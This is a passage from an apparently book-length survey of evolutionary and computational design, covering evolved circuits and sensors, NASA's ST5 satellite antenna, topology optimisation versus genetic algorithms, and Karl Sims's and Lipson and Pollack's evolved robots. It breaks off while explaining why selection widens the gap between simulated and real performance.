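Bird and Layzell concluded from the radio that simulating the evolution of a new kind of sensor is practically impossible. They had in mind sensors like the mammalian ear. One of its tiny bones descends from a bone that was once part of the gill apparatus in fish and later propped up the jaw. They call an evolved sensor new if it responds to something the organism did not use before, and if the organism, not an experimenter, determined what that would be.

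Bird, Layzell and colleagues argue in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003) that anyone who writes a simulation has to state how each stimulus affects each sensor. The programmer also leaves out everything that seems irrelevant, since otherwise the program would be far too slow. The possible interactions are therefore fixed before the first generation, and selection can only choose among them. They compare this to making new words from a fixed alphabet, and the evolved radio to adding a letter.

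They knew of only one earlier device that had done this. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. Pask rewarded behaviour he wanted by supplying more current, which allowed more growth. The threads were also sensitive to vibration, temperature, chemistry and magnetic fields, so a structure that responded usefully to one of these could receive more current. In about half a day he trained a dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, and he grew others that detected magnetism or acidity. Pask's "ear" shows that a physical system can acquire a sensor nobody designed, but it had no population and no genotype, so it provides little evidence about whether simulated evolution could do the same.

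The argument is weak where it claims that the programmer must list the interactions, because programmers can write down general laws instead without foreseeing what will follow from them. Silva and Colombini programmed how solid parts collide, and got a jammed gear that scored highly by vibrating. Thompson did something comparable with circuits in *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* (1995). He programmed a simulation of 100 logic gates with delays of 1 to 5 nanoseconds and selected for a 1 kHz oscillation. The resulting circuit used a method he had not programmed. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, reports that it oscillated at 4 kHz by combining two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency. Two signals at 100 MHz and 100.004 MHz, for instance, drift in and out of step 4,000 times a second.

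That circuit sensed nothing outside itself, so it isn't a counterexample. But suppose a simulator calculated the electromagnetic fields around the motherboard and included a computer giving off radio waves. A metal track could then act as an aerial even though no one had written a rule for aerials. Bird and Layzell might reply that the programmer had built in the new sense by including radio waves. But the real transistors and tracks could also respond to radio waves before the experiment began. If using radio waves counts as a new sense on the real board, it should also count on a simulated board with the same physics.

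So the argument applies only to simulations that leave out the relevant physics. Two of Bird and Layzell's own checks suggest that this still includes nearly all practical cases. A circuit simulator reproduced the behaviour of the circuit that needed the oscilloscope once a resistor stood in for the oscilloscope, but by then Layzell knew what to add. He and Bird also report simulating the 25 kHz oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuit, but the simulated circuits failed to oscillate. Even with the working circuit in front of them, they couldn't tell which physics was missing, and someone writing a simulation in advance would have even less information. This evidence supports their usual description of the task as "practically impossible", but it doesn't follow that only physical systems could ever do it, as they write in one place.

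### Koza's simulated circuits

John Koza, who developed genetic programming, evolved circuits in a simulator instead of real hardware. By 1998 his group had evolved an amplifier and a crossover filter, which sends high notes to one loudspeaker and low notes to another. Layzell notes that nobody had yet built either circuit. Koza's encoding favoured layouts like those engineers use, and some of his group's circuits matched designs that other inventors had already patented. Lohn told Salon that several evolutionary algorithms had arrived at patented designs.

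A match with a patent shows that selection can reach a design an expert once thought worth protecting, without a copy of it as a target. These circuits may look less strange than Thompson's because they evolved in simulators. Standard simulators are built for the usual ways engineers use transistors, and are accurate mainly for those uses. Layzell warned that an unconventional circuit evolved in such a program would probably fail when built, an example of what roboticists call the reality gap. Simulated circuits can still be original within these limits. An engineer would normally design a crossover filter as two independent filters, but Koza's evolved one had many connections between the two halves.

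The simulator isolated these circuits from stray radio signals, soldering irons and the quirks of any single chip. According to Whitley and colleagues, simulation became the dominant approach because manufacturers need designs that work the same way on every device.

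## An antenna evolved for three NASA satellites

Layzell's circuits had acquired an antenna by accident. A group led by Jason Lohn at NASA's Ames Research Center deliberately evolved one, which NASA then flew. The mission had written requirements, and a contractor was designing a rival antenna for it by hand.

The Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission tested new equipment on three small satellites, each about 53 cm across and weighing 25 kg with full tanks. For three months, they were to measure how solar activity affects the magnetosphere, the region where the Earth's magnetic field dominates. Each satellite had two antennas, one on top and one underneath.

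### What the antenna had to do

The satellites were to orbit at about 35,000 km and communicate with a 34-metre dish on the ground. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, set out what this demanded:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Transmitting frequency | 8,470 MHz |
| Receiving frequency | 7,209.125 MHz |
| Gain | at least 0 dBic from 40° to 80° off the antenna's axis, all the way round |
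| Polarisation | right-hand circular |
| Standing wave ratio | below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency, below 1.5 at the receiving one |
| Size | within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across |
| Mass | under 165 g |

Gain measures how strongly an antenna radiates in a given direction. It is expressed here in dBic, relative to an imaginary antenna that sends circularly polarised waves (waves whose electric field rotates as they travel) equally in all directions. At 0 dBic the two antennas are equally strong in that direction, and every extra 3 decibels doubles the power. The standing wave ratio shows how much of the signal the antenna reflects back into the cable. At a ratio of 1.2 it reflects a little under 1% of the power, and at 1.5 it reflects 4%.

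The hard part was getting both a wide beam of circularly polarised waves and a wide range of frequencies from one antenna. The mission also issued a "desired" pattern with more gain near the horizon (2 dBic at 80° and 4 dBic at 90°). The Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University won the contract and designed an antenna by conventional methods, while Lohn's group worked independently.

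### Two ways to encode a bent wire

Based on experience with wire antennas, the group decided in advance that theirs would have four identical arms, each turned 90° from the next. So the program had to evolve only one arm, which it copied to make the other three.

One algorithm encoded the arm as a list of numbers, the coordinates of each point along the wire. An arm with four straight segments needed 12 numbers. The population had 50 designs, half of which survived each generation, and a run lasted at most 100 generations. For each frequency f, the program calculated

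$$PQ_f=\sum_{\text{gain}<T}(\text{gain}-T)^2$$

over the directions between 40° and 80° where the gain fell short of a target T of 3 dBic. The fitness was the total for the two frequencies, and lower was better. Because of the squaring, one direction that was 4 decibels short cost 16 points, while four directions that were each 1 decibel short cost only 4 between them. The standing wave ratio played no part.

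The other algorithm encoded the arm as a small program. Its commands were to go forward, laying wire of a given length and thickness, or to turn by some angle about one of three axes. The commands formed a tree, and where the tree branched, so did the wire. This population had 200 designs and a mutation rate of 50%. Its fitness function, again to be minimised, multiplied three terms:

$$F = v'_t\,v'_r\times\Bigl(1+0.1\sum_{i,j}\max(0,\;0.5-g_{ij})\Bigr)\times(1+0.1\,n)$$

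Here g_ij is the gain in one direction, and n is the number of sampled directions where the gain was below 0.01 dBic. Directions were sampled every 5° between 40° and 90° and all the way round. The first two factors are adjusted standing wave ratios for transmitting and receiving. A transmitting ratio v above 1.15 counted as v + 2(v − 1.15), and a receiving ratio v above 1.25 counted as v + 2(v − 1.25). Ratios between 1.1 and these limits did not change, and ratios below 1.1 earned no extra credit.

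The sample covers about 800 directions, but a gain of −1.5 dBic in just one of them multiplies the second term by 1.2 and the third by 1.1, which makes the whole score about a third worse. The targets were slightly stricter than the requirements (0.5 dBic instead of 0) to leave room for errors in the simulation.

### Simulation and manufacturing error

Both algorithms scored their designs with the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, a program that divides a wire into short pieces, calculates the current in each and adds up the radio waves they give off. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths wide, so simulating all of it would have been slow. During evolution, the group modeled the antenna on an infinite sheet of metal, then rechecked the good designs on a sheet the size and shape of the satellite's top. According to a NASA announcement carried by SpaceNews, the software ran on 120 personal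 computers, took about 10 hours to produce the first design and examined millions of candidates.

Wire can't be bent exactly as a computer specifies, so the branching algorithm tested each design several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and used the worst score. An antenna that worked only in one exact shape would therefore score badly. Thompson had proposed a similar remedy for his tone detector, scoring each circuit on about ten chips. Lohn and his group found that antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

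### The evolved antenna and the contractor's helix

The group built the best antenna from each algorithm. The branching one, named ST5-3-10, came from a program that used up to a dozen turning commands in a row where two would have been enough. Lohn and colleagues tested it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves. They called it 100% compliant, but the standing wave ratios they measured were slightly over the limits. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would pass once this was corrected. Their claim of compliance on this requirement therefore depended on a prediction, which may well be right.

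The contractor's antenna was a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound around a common axis. In a 2004 award entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that it had failed to meet the mission requirements and that theirs had met them. This is true but a little unfair. The mission's managers were willing to accept an antenna closer to the desired pattern, so the contractor had optimised the helix for high gain between 75° and 90° at the transmitting frequency. Which antenna was better depended partly on the pattern used to score them.

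The group's assessment of its two evolved antennas became more favourable over time. In *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (2008), Lohn, Hornby and Linden called both "comparable in performance" to the helix. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011), they wrote that both had outperformed the helix.

ST5-3-10 covered the required angles more evenly than the helix, and it needed no phasing circuit, the extra electronics that feed a helix's wires at staggered times. Linden, Hornby and colleagues also measured pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite. Two helices reached 38% efficiency, a helix paired with an evolved antenna reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%.

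They estimated that the evolved antenna took three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the helix. The three months can't include all of the software development, because NASA announced that its scientists had spent two years on it. Presumably the contractor's five months also left out the time spent writing its design software.

### A new orbit

ST5-3-10 was already going through flight tests when the mission changed launch vehicle, which put the satellites into a much lower orbit (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005). The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40°, the region directly above it, which the first specification did not cover.

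Although −5 dBic is only about a third of the power of the imaginary reference antenna, no antenna with four identical arms in this arrangement could meet the requirement, because the symmetry makes their signals cancel straight up. The group switched to a single arm, and ruled out branches because they had found branching antennas difficult to build precisely enough.

Then they rewrote the fitness function. The standing wave term stayed the same, but each angle now had its own target gain T and lower limit L. A gain g earned the penalty

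$$p=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g\ge T\\ T-g & \text{if } L\le g<T\\ (T-L)+3(L-g) & \text{if } g<L\end{cases}$$

multiplied by a weight. From 0° to 80° the target was 2 dBic and the limit 0. At 85° and 90° they were −3 and −5. At the transmitting frequency the weight was 0.4 near the vertical and rose to 4 at 70°. So a gain of −1 dBic earned a penalty of 5 at either angle, which cost 2 points at 20° and 20 points at 70°. A new term penalised variation in gain around the antenna. The satellites spun about 40 times a minute, and an uneven antenna would have made the signal rise and fall with every turn.

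Within a month of the change, the group had designed, built and tested two new antennas, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2010). Both performed acceptably. NASA approved one of them, ST5-33-142-7, and launched the satellites on 22 March 2006. Three copies flew, one on each satellite, until the mission ended on 30 June. Each satellite had two antennas, and according to a note in the bibliographic record of the paper by Hornby and colleagues, NASA also flew a conventional helix. If so, each satellite paired an evolved antenna with a helix, the combination that had reached 80% on the mock-up.

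Linden and colleagues describe the changes to their system as minimal and mostly confined to the fitness function. That may be a fair description of the code, but dropping the four arms was essential. If the group had changed only the fitness function, the program could have run forever without finding an antenna that worked. People had to see that no design the program could represent would work, and then choose a better set of designs for it to search.

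### Whether selection was the best way to search

People supplied the basic form of the antenna, the feed wire, the size limits, the encoding, the simulator and the requirements, and selection produced the bends. This is a much clearer achievement than the weasel program's, because both of the antenna's fitness functions scored only radio performance, not shape. The result was a crooked, organic-looking wire that Lohn and his group thought an expert would be unlikely to produce.

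The case doesn't show that selection beats other ways of searching. Lohn and his group were trying to deliver a working antenna, and they said they had made no attempt to compare their algorithms with each other or with other search techniques. They also didn't repeat the runs to see how often each algorithm succeeded. They argued for evolution on the grounds that the optimisation methods antenna designers normally used needed a first guess close to the final design, while evolution could start from random wires. That is a reason to try evolution, but random guessing doesn't need a close first guess either. A proper test would give several methods the same number of simulations and compare the antennas they found. The two algorithms had different encodings and fitness functions, yet their antennas performed very similarly, so perhaps a range of methods would have worked.

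The group's next project relied heavily on a different method, hill climbing, which repeatedly alters a single design. The project was to design an antenna made of a row of wire crosses for a planned communications satellite, TDRS-C. The group first ran about 150 evolutionary searches of up to 50,000 simulations each. The best design from each search then went through hill climbing for up to 100,000 more simulations, and the 23 best results got up to another 100,000 each. If every search used its full allowance, hill climbing accounted for about 70% of the simulations. One of the resulting designs exceeded the specification. The group used evolution again for the final tuning, and the built antenna largely matched the simulation. It also did the work of the two types of element the specification had called for.

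In *Small Antenna Handbook*, the antenna engineers Robert Hansen and Robert Collin complain that it has become fashionable to let optimisers design wire antennas with little regard for physics. They argue that when wire runs in all directions, many of the currents cancel, the extra length wastes power, and the antenna generally works over only a narrow range of frequencies. Their examples include earlier work by Derek Linden, a member of the ST5 group. A reader quotes the passage in *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms*, an online discussion of the NASA work.

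The criticism concerns antennas that are small compared with the wavelength. The ST5 antenna fitted into a space 2.5 cm wide, which is more than half a wavelength at both of its frequencies, and the efficiency measured on the mock-up was high, so these objections are weak in its case. Another reader complained that it would be hard to verify every bend in such a wire, which is more consistent with the group's own trouble building branching antennas.

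### Evolving a neutrino detector's antenna

Engineers were still evolving antennas in 2025, with scoring that took far more computation. *Designing Optimized Antennas for Science Applications Using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Rolla, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes designs for the Askaryan Radio Array, which is designed to detect the radio pulses that very energetic neutrinos cause in the Antarctic ice. Each antenna was a tree of up to seven cuboids, cylinders, cones and spheres, and had to fit down a 15 cm borehole.

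An early version of their program evolved shapes towards a target shape, much like the weasel program. A later one aimed at target patterns of gain. The 2025 version scored each antenna by how well the detector would work with it. One simulator calculated the antenna's gain at 37 frequencies between 200 and 800 MHz, and another fired 1.2 million simulated neutrinos at the ice. The fitness was

$$[V\Omega]_{\text{eff}}=4\pi V_{\text{ice}}\frac{N_{\text{detected}}}{N_{\text{simulated}}}$$

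where V_ice is the volume of ice simulated. Evaluating one antenna took about five minutes on a supercomputer, spread over as many as 200 processes. The group ran several evaluations at once and finished about one a minute, so the roughly 10,000 designs represent about a week of computing.

The neutrinos were random, so some antennas scored well by luck. The random variation in a design's score had a standard deviation of about 0.2, while the best design eventually scored 5.6. Among 6,000 equally good antennas, the luckiest would typically score about 0.7 too high and then repeatedly become a parent. The ST5 group had dealt with random variation by testing each design several times and keeping the worst score, but repeated tests were impractical for Rolla and colleagues. After about 6,000 evaluations, they raised the number of neutrinos to 3 million and rescored the whole population. They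 also kept adding new random designs and partly shielded them from competition with older ones.

Evolution soon produced lopsided versions of the biconical antenna, a standard design that the detector already uses, and then improved on them. The best ones joined a cuboid to a cylinder, or two cylinders together, and detected more simulated neutrinos than the antenna now in the ice. The comparison was entirely simulated, with every part modelled as a perfect conductor, and these antennas have not yet been physically tested as ST5-3-10 was at Goddard.

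## Load-bearing structures and other shapes

The 2025 neutrino antennas were only simulated, whereas the first shapes that Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel evolved, in Berlin in the 1960s, had to be physical objects because nobody could calculate the flows they had to work in. For a load-bearing structure such as a bracket or a wing, a computer can calculate how much each piece contributes to stiffness, and methods that use this information need far fewer trials than selection does. These methods produced some of the best-known structures that engineers call "evolved", without any breeding.

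### Plates and nozzles in the laboratory

Rechenberg and Schwefel were students at the hydrodynamics institute of the Technical University of Berlin who wanted to find shapes with low drag. On 12 June 1964 they tested a method in a wind tunnel on a plate made of six flat strips connected by five hinges. *Evolutionary Computation Classics* (2006), a blog history of the field, gives the number of possible shapes as 345,025,251, which is 51^5, with 51 settings for each hinge. The students already knew that the plate would have the least drag when it was flat, so they could check whether the method found that shape.

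Adjusting one hinge at a time left the plate stuck in an S-shaped fold, and so did following a gradient estimated from drag measurements. Rechenberg then suggested random changes. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, reduce the method to two rules. The experimenter changes all the variables at once, mostly by small random amounts, and keeps the new settings unless they make the object worse. The students chose the changes by throwing chips marked plus on one side and minus on the other. With two chips, a variable went up on two pluses, down on two minuses, and stayed the same on a mixed throw, which happens half the time.

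Rechenberg (2000) reports that the plate in the first experiment was practically flat after 300 generations, although it made no progress between generations 80 and 180. Other runs took about 200 generations. A slight curve remained, which selection could not remove because the extra drag it caused was too small to measure. Some critics had predicted that the method would take years, or even millions of years. Others were unimpressed by such an obvious answer, so the experimenters changed the wind direction and repeated the experiment.

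Random changes beat a gradient here because a small turn of one hinge can change the drag by less than the measurement error, and then the estimated slope may point the wrong way. Moving several hinges at once can also open a fold that no single hinge can.

Schwefel later moved to the research laboratory of the electrical company AEG, where he and a colleague named Klockgether evolved a nozzle in which hot water flashes into steam. They wanted as much thrust as possible, and the best shape was unknown. No simulation of such a nozzle existed, so they built each one from conical pieces. TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES* describes a genotype that listed the number of segments on either side of the throat, the nozzle's narrowest point, and the diameter at each joint. The throat was always 6 mm across, and the joints were 10 mm apart. Mutation altered the diameters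 in steps of 2 mm. It could also delete or duplicate a segment, so the nozzle could grow longer and its throat could move.

About 200 trials produced 45 improvements. The final shape looked so strange that at first nobody understood why it worked. Beyer and Schwefel call it the best shape known so far and "perhaps optimal". Nobody applied it to rockets, because a bigger nozzle would have needed a new set of experiments.

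In his 1971 dissertation, Rechenberg analysed how fast this kind of search can progress. On two simple mathematical landscapes, progress was fastest when about one mutation in five was an improvement. A program can therefore take larger steps when more than a fifth of mutations succeed and smaller steps when fewer do. He also found that progress per trial is inversely proportional to the number of variables. This hardly matters for five hinges, but it does for a structure with thousands of variables.

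### Where to put the material

The standard problem in structural design is to place a limited amount of material so that a loaded part bends as little as possible. Engineers call this topology optimisation when the program can put holes anywhere and so determines the layout as well as the dimensions.

The program divides the available space into small blocks, called finite elements, and gives each element e a density ρ_e, from 0 for empty to 1 for solid. The problem is then

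$$\min_{\rho}\; c=f^{T}u\quad\text{subject to}\quad K(\rho)\,u=f,\qquad \sum_e v_e\rho_e\le V,\qquad 0\le\rho_e\le 1$$

Here f lists the forces on the corners of the elements, u lists how far the corners move, and K is a matrix that describes the stiffness of the whole structure. Solving K(ρ)u = f for u is the finite-element step, and it takes nearly all the computing time. The compliance c is the load multiplied by the distance it moves, so a stiffer structure has a lower c. In the volume limit, v_e is the volume of an element and V is the amount of material allowed.

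An evolutionary algorithm can represent each design as a string of zeros and ones, marking each element as empty or solid. It scores each design with one finite-element calculation and breeds from the best. The density-based method adjusts a single design and lets elements take values between empty and solid during the process, so it can calculate how the compliance changes with each element's density.

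To discourage half-filled elements in the final design, the program multiplies an element's stiffness by ρ_e^p, where p is usually 3. An element at half density uses half the material but has only an eighth of the stiffness, which is a bad bargain. Now suppose that the density of one element changes slightly. The load stays the same, so the changes in K and u must cancel:

$$\frac{\partial K}{\partial\rho_e}u+K\frac{\partial u}{\partial\rho_e}=0$$

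Multiplying by u^T, and using the fact that u^T K = f^T, gives

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial\rho_e}=-u^{T}\frac{\partial K}{\partial\rho_e}u=-p\,\rho_e^{\,p-1}\,u_e^{T}k_0u_e$$

where k₀ is the stiffness matrix of one solid element and u_e contains the movements of that element's corners. Everything on the right is known after one finite-element calculation. The same calculation that scores the design therefore also shows, for every element at once, how much a little more material would help. (Neural networks get their gradients at a similarly low cost.)

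The last expression is proportional to the energy that an element stores as it deforms. If one of two equally dense elements stores four times as much energy as the other, adding material to it reduces the compliance four times as much. The program moves material towards the elements that store more energy, recalculates, and repeats until the design settles. It also averages each element with its neighbours to prevent meaningless checkerboard patterns.

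### Sixty calculations against nearly twenty thousand

In *On the usefulness of non-gradient approaches in topology optimization*, Sigmund (2011) compared the two approaches on a short beam fixed at one end and loaded at the other. The beam had 24 by 12 elements, half of which could be solid. Even with the amount of material fixed, there are about 10^85 possible designs.

The evolutionary results came from a paper Wu and Tseng published the year before. They used differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm that makes new designs from the differences between members of the population. In one run they let all 288 elements vary, and in another they forced the beam to be symmetrical, which left 144 elements to vary. Sigmund solved the 288-element version with a free gradient-based program and then rounded every density to 0 or 1.

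| Method | Variables | Finite-element calculations | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 288 | 19,800 | 65.79 |
| Differential evolution, symmetrical beam | 144 | 15,730 | 64.25 |
| Gradient method, then rounding | 288 | 60 | 64.18 |

The best evolved beam was almost exactly as stiff as Sigmund's, but finding it took about 260 times as many calculations. Evolution also did worse with 288 variables than with 144, although it could still have produced every symmetrical beam. So it had not found the best design, even on a problem much too coarse for real engineering.

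Sigmund pointed out that one could beat Wu and Tseng without a formula for the gradient. A program could change each density slightly, one at a time, and measure the change in compliance. This takes 289 calculations per step, or 17,340 for 60 steps, which is fewer than Wu and Tseng's 19,800.

He also argued that evolution could not solve even slightly larger problems, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of elements. But the work needed to find a good design does not necessarily grow as fast. The weasel program found its target among 10^40 possible strings in only a few dozen generations. When Wu and Tseng doubled the number of variables, their algorithm used only about a quarter more calculations, though with a worse result. Rechenberg's analysis suggests that on a smooth landscape the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

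But even proportional growth is a serious disadvantage when the number of calculations the competing method needs barely grows. Sigmund ran the same beam with 20,000 elements and needed 42 calculations, fewer than he needed with 288 elements. When he averaged neighbouring elements in a different way, he needed 455, and he could not explain the difference. With 80,000 elements and a slower, more careful procedure, he needed 779 calculations to produce a beam full of thin struts that was 3% stiffer and closely resembled the theoretical optimum.

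Sigmund was irritated that such papers kept appearing. Researchers often recommended evolution because it runs well on many processors at once. He answered that this was a poor reason to waste a supercomputer's electricity. He also thought graduate students shouldn't spend three years on obviously inferior methods. He proposed that journals accept a new non-gradient method only if it handled at least 1,000 elements and did no worse than the one-at-a-time gradient, or if it addressed a problem that ordinary gradient methods probably couldn't solve.

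### Problems that gradients handle badly

There are such problems, though Sigmund had trouble finding many. Some mechanisms snap from one stable position to another, so their performance can jump when the design changes slightly. The arrangement of atoms in an alloy can have a great many local optima, with no obvious way to smooth them out. For materials that block certain frequencies of light, the good designs can form separate groups with no gradual path between them. In that case, Sigmund and a colleague tested every possible layout of 16 variables, including good ones that a genetic algorithm might have missed, and refined the best with gradients.

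*Evolutionary Black-Box Topology Optimization* accepts that evolutionary methods need more computation, but recommends them where a gradient is missing or hard to get, where there are many optima, or where a design has several objectives. Many commercial simulators return only a score, not a gradient. Sigmund suggests estimating the gradient by changing one variable at a time, but this method failed on the folded plate in 1964, when the measurements were noisy and the search could get stuck on a bad shape.

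Selection with several objectives suits an engineer who wants a range of designs from one run. A gradient method usually needs one combined score, so someone has to decide in advance how many grams a little extra stiffness is worth. A population can hold compromises from light and flexible to heavy and stiff, so the engineer can make that decision at the end. Discrete choices, such as which of twelve standard beams to buy, are also awkward for gradient methods because there is nothing between one beam and the next. Even so, engineers can sometimes replace a discrete choice with a continuous one. Sigmund gives the example of ordering the layers in a composite panel, a problem to which many researchers had applied genetic algorithms.

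Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different problems. Sigmund's comparison settles the question against selection for stiffness, where adding material never makes a structure less stiff and the gradient takes almost no extra computation. He warned that nearly any rule of thumb can do well on that problem, and that new methods should be tested on harder ones. The same caution applies to using his comparison as evidence against selection in general. Schwefel and Klockgether, for example, could not have calculated a gradient for their nozzle, because they had no equations to differentiate.

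### "Evolved" structures that nobody bred

Evolutionary structural optimisation, the subject of a 1997 book by Xie and Steven, starts with a solid block, calculates the stresses, deletes the least-stressed material, and repeats. Despite its name, it isn't simulated evolution. The program works on a single design with no offspring or rivals, so nothing is inherited or selected, and the deletions aren't random. The process is more like a bone thinning where it carries little load. Sigmund classes it as a gradient-based method because the program uses the calculated effect of each element to decide which to remove.

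Gradient methods can also work at a scale where breeding would be impractical. Aage and colleagues (2017), in *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design*, used the density-based method with 1.1 billion elements to design the inside of a full-size wing for an aircraft like the Boeing 777. Large structures need such fine divisions because their parts are thin. A bridge girder, for example, can be 20 to 40 m wide and made of plates 6 mm thick. Testing a change to each element separately would have taken over a billion simulations of the whole wing.

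Aage and colleagues estimated that their wing design, which exists only as a computer model, would be 2 to 5% lighter than current wings and save 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel per aircraft per year. Its internal structure resembles the bone in a bird's beak. The design looks at least as organic as the ST5 antenna but was not produced by simulated evolution, so a strange, natural-looking shape is no evidence that a design evolved.

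NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center has built and tested smaller parts. Ryan McClelland, an engineer there, calls them evolved structures and says in NASA's account of the work that they look "somewhat alien and weird". In *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, McClelland (2022) writes that he used a commercial program, Autodesk Fusion 360. The engineer enters the loads, the bolt positions, the areas that must stay empty and the manufacturing method, and the program produces several designs. McClelland names topology optimisation as the key underlying method and describes no population, mutation or inheritance. He doesn't specify whether the program varies material densities or moves the part's boundary, the two leading techniques.

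His main example is a bracket for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope that studies planets around other stars. The bracket had to hold a 1.35 kg mirror assembly, survive a shock of ten times gravity when the parachute opened, and weigh about 0.2 kg. Its lowest natural frequency had to be above 100 Hz so that the telescope's cooler would not make it vibrate. Two experienced engineers spent two days on four successive designs. With the software, one engineer spent about half an hour entering the requirements, and the computer ran for about an hour.

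McClelland reports that the software's designs had more than three times the stiffness for their mass. A machined version had 740 hertz per kilogram and a 3D-printed one 885, against 240 for the engineers' third design. He left out their fourth, which met the requirements but would have been hard to make. The comparison covers only one bracket and one pair of engineers, and it comes from the developer of the new process. The time saved is less doubtful, although McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* gives a more cautious figure of one day for an experienced user to design and check a simple part.

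Goddard made four versions of the bracket and vibrated three of them. Their lowest frequencies were within 3% of the predictions. The brackets also generally took over 200% more load than predicted before failing, probably because the predictions were based on the stress at each part's single worst point. The simulation had predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the machined one, but the machined one was significantly stronger. McClelland suspects the figures for the printed alloys, which he had taken from the manufacturers' data sheets.

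## Robot bodies and controllers, from simulation to the real world

A moving robot is harder to simulate than a stationary bracket, whose stiffness engineers can predict well. The simulation must also model friction, collisions and imperfect motors, and a small error in any of these can make a gait fail on the real robot. Researchers still evolve robots in simulation because testing thousands of real ones takes too long. Some of the results have worked as well in reality as in simulation, while others have hardly worked.

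### Karl Sims's virtual creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated three-dimensional world. He evolved their bodies and nervous systems together, whereas earlier experimenters had evolved controllers for bodies that a person had designed.

The genotype was a graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them. Each node described a block's size, the type of joint that held it, and how far the joint could bend. Each arrow specified where to attach another block, and at what angle and scale. An arrow from a node back to itself could produce a tail by repeating the block, up to a limit stored in the node. Two arrows from a body node to the same leg node made two legs, and one could be the mirror image of the other. A mutation in the leg node therefore changed both legs.

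Each node also contained a smaller graph that described the block's part of the nervous system. Sensors measured joint angles, contact and the direction of a light. Each "neuron" computed one of 23 functions, such as a sum, a sine, a memory or a regular oscillation, and the neurons' outputs drove the joints. The program copied this circuit along with the block, so each new leg came with its own controller. Connections between neighbouring blocks allowed the legs to coordinate.

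The simulation included gravity, friction and collisions. For water, Sims switched gravity off and made every moving surface meet resistance in proportion to its area and speed, without simulating the flow of the water itself. He bred creatures for four tasks:

- Swimmers scored for their speed away from the starting point, so swimming in circles earned little. The end of the test counted extra, so one good push at the start wasn't enough.
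- Walkers scored for horizontal speed. A tall creature could have cheated by falling over, so Sims first let each one collapse, with its muscles off, until it stopped sinking.
- Jumpers scored for the height of their lowest part.
- Followers scored for their average speed towards a light, which Sims put in a different place for each trial.

A population usually had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation. Mutated copies of one parent made up 40% of the offspring, crossover produced 30%, and grafting part of one parent's graph onto another's produced the remaining 30%. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

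Many of the swimmers paddled or wagged a tail, but some had sets of matching flippers, and others wound through the water like snakes. On land, creatures shuffled, hopped, crawled like inchworms, or waved a limb in the air to rock themselves forward. Some of the swimmers that followed a light evolved steering fins. Sims moved one of the snake-like swimmers onto land, where it evolved to crawl.

The fitness functions rewarded movement and had no terms for flippers or legs. But the encoding helped, because a single mutation could add a matching limb with a working circuit. Sims also ran many separate evolutions and inspected the best creature from each, since any one population tended to become uniform. In a second project, *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behaviour by Competition*, he made pairs of creatures fight for control of a shared resource. Taylor and Massey reported in *Recent Developments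 in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that by 2001 several researchers had repeated his results on ordinary PCs.

### Robots from a 3D printer

Sims suggested restricting the graphs to creatures that someone could build, and then building the best ones. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, did something similar with simpler parts: bars with ball joints, motors that changed the length of a bar, and artificial neurons that controlled the motors. The robots had no sensors, so they could only repeat a pattern of movement.

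Each run started with 200 empty designs, and mutations added, removed, split and connected parts. Fitness was the distance a robot's centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network. Usually nothing moved for several tens of generations, because a robot can't move without a neuron whose output changes and a connection from that neuron to a bar. A run took 300 to 600 generations and about 100,000 evaluations.

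The simulator treated motion as a series of poses, each stable on its own. This ruled out jumping, but it made motion simple to calculate, and slow movements are easier to reproduce in reality. Another program added joints and motor mounts to selected winners, and a 3D printer made each body as a single piece in 12 to 22 hours. A person then snapped in the motors.

Lipson and Pollack measured how far three of the robots travelled. The printed versions were smaller than the simulated ones, so the table gives the real distances adjusted for size, with the raw distances in brackets.

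| Robot | Simulated distance (cm) | Real distance (cm) | Real as share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 (35) | 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 (18) | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 (15) | 27% |

Lipson and Pollack wrote that their machines faithfully reproduced the behaviour of their virtual ancestors. That fairly describes how the robots moved, since each used the same mechanism as in the simulation, but not how far they travelled. Of the three robots, the tetrahedron travelled the shortest distance in simulation and the longest in reality. Lipson and Pollack attributed the shortfall in the other two to limbs slipping on the surface, which meant that their model of friction was unrealistic.

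### Why selection widens the reality gap

The reality gap is the performance a design evolved in simulation loses when somebody builds it. Three robots are too few to establish a pattern, but there is a general reason to expect the designs that perform best in simulation to lose the most.

Suppose that a design's score is

$$s = t + e$$

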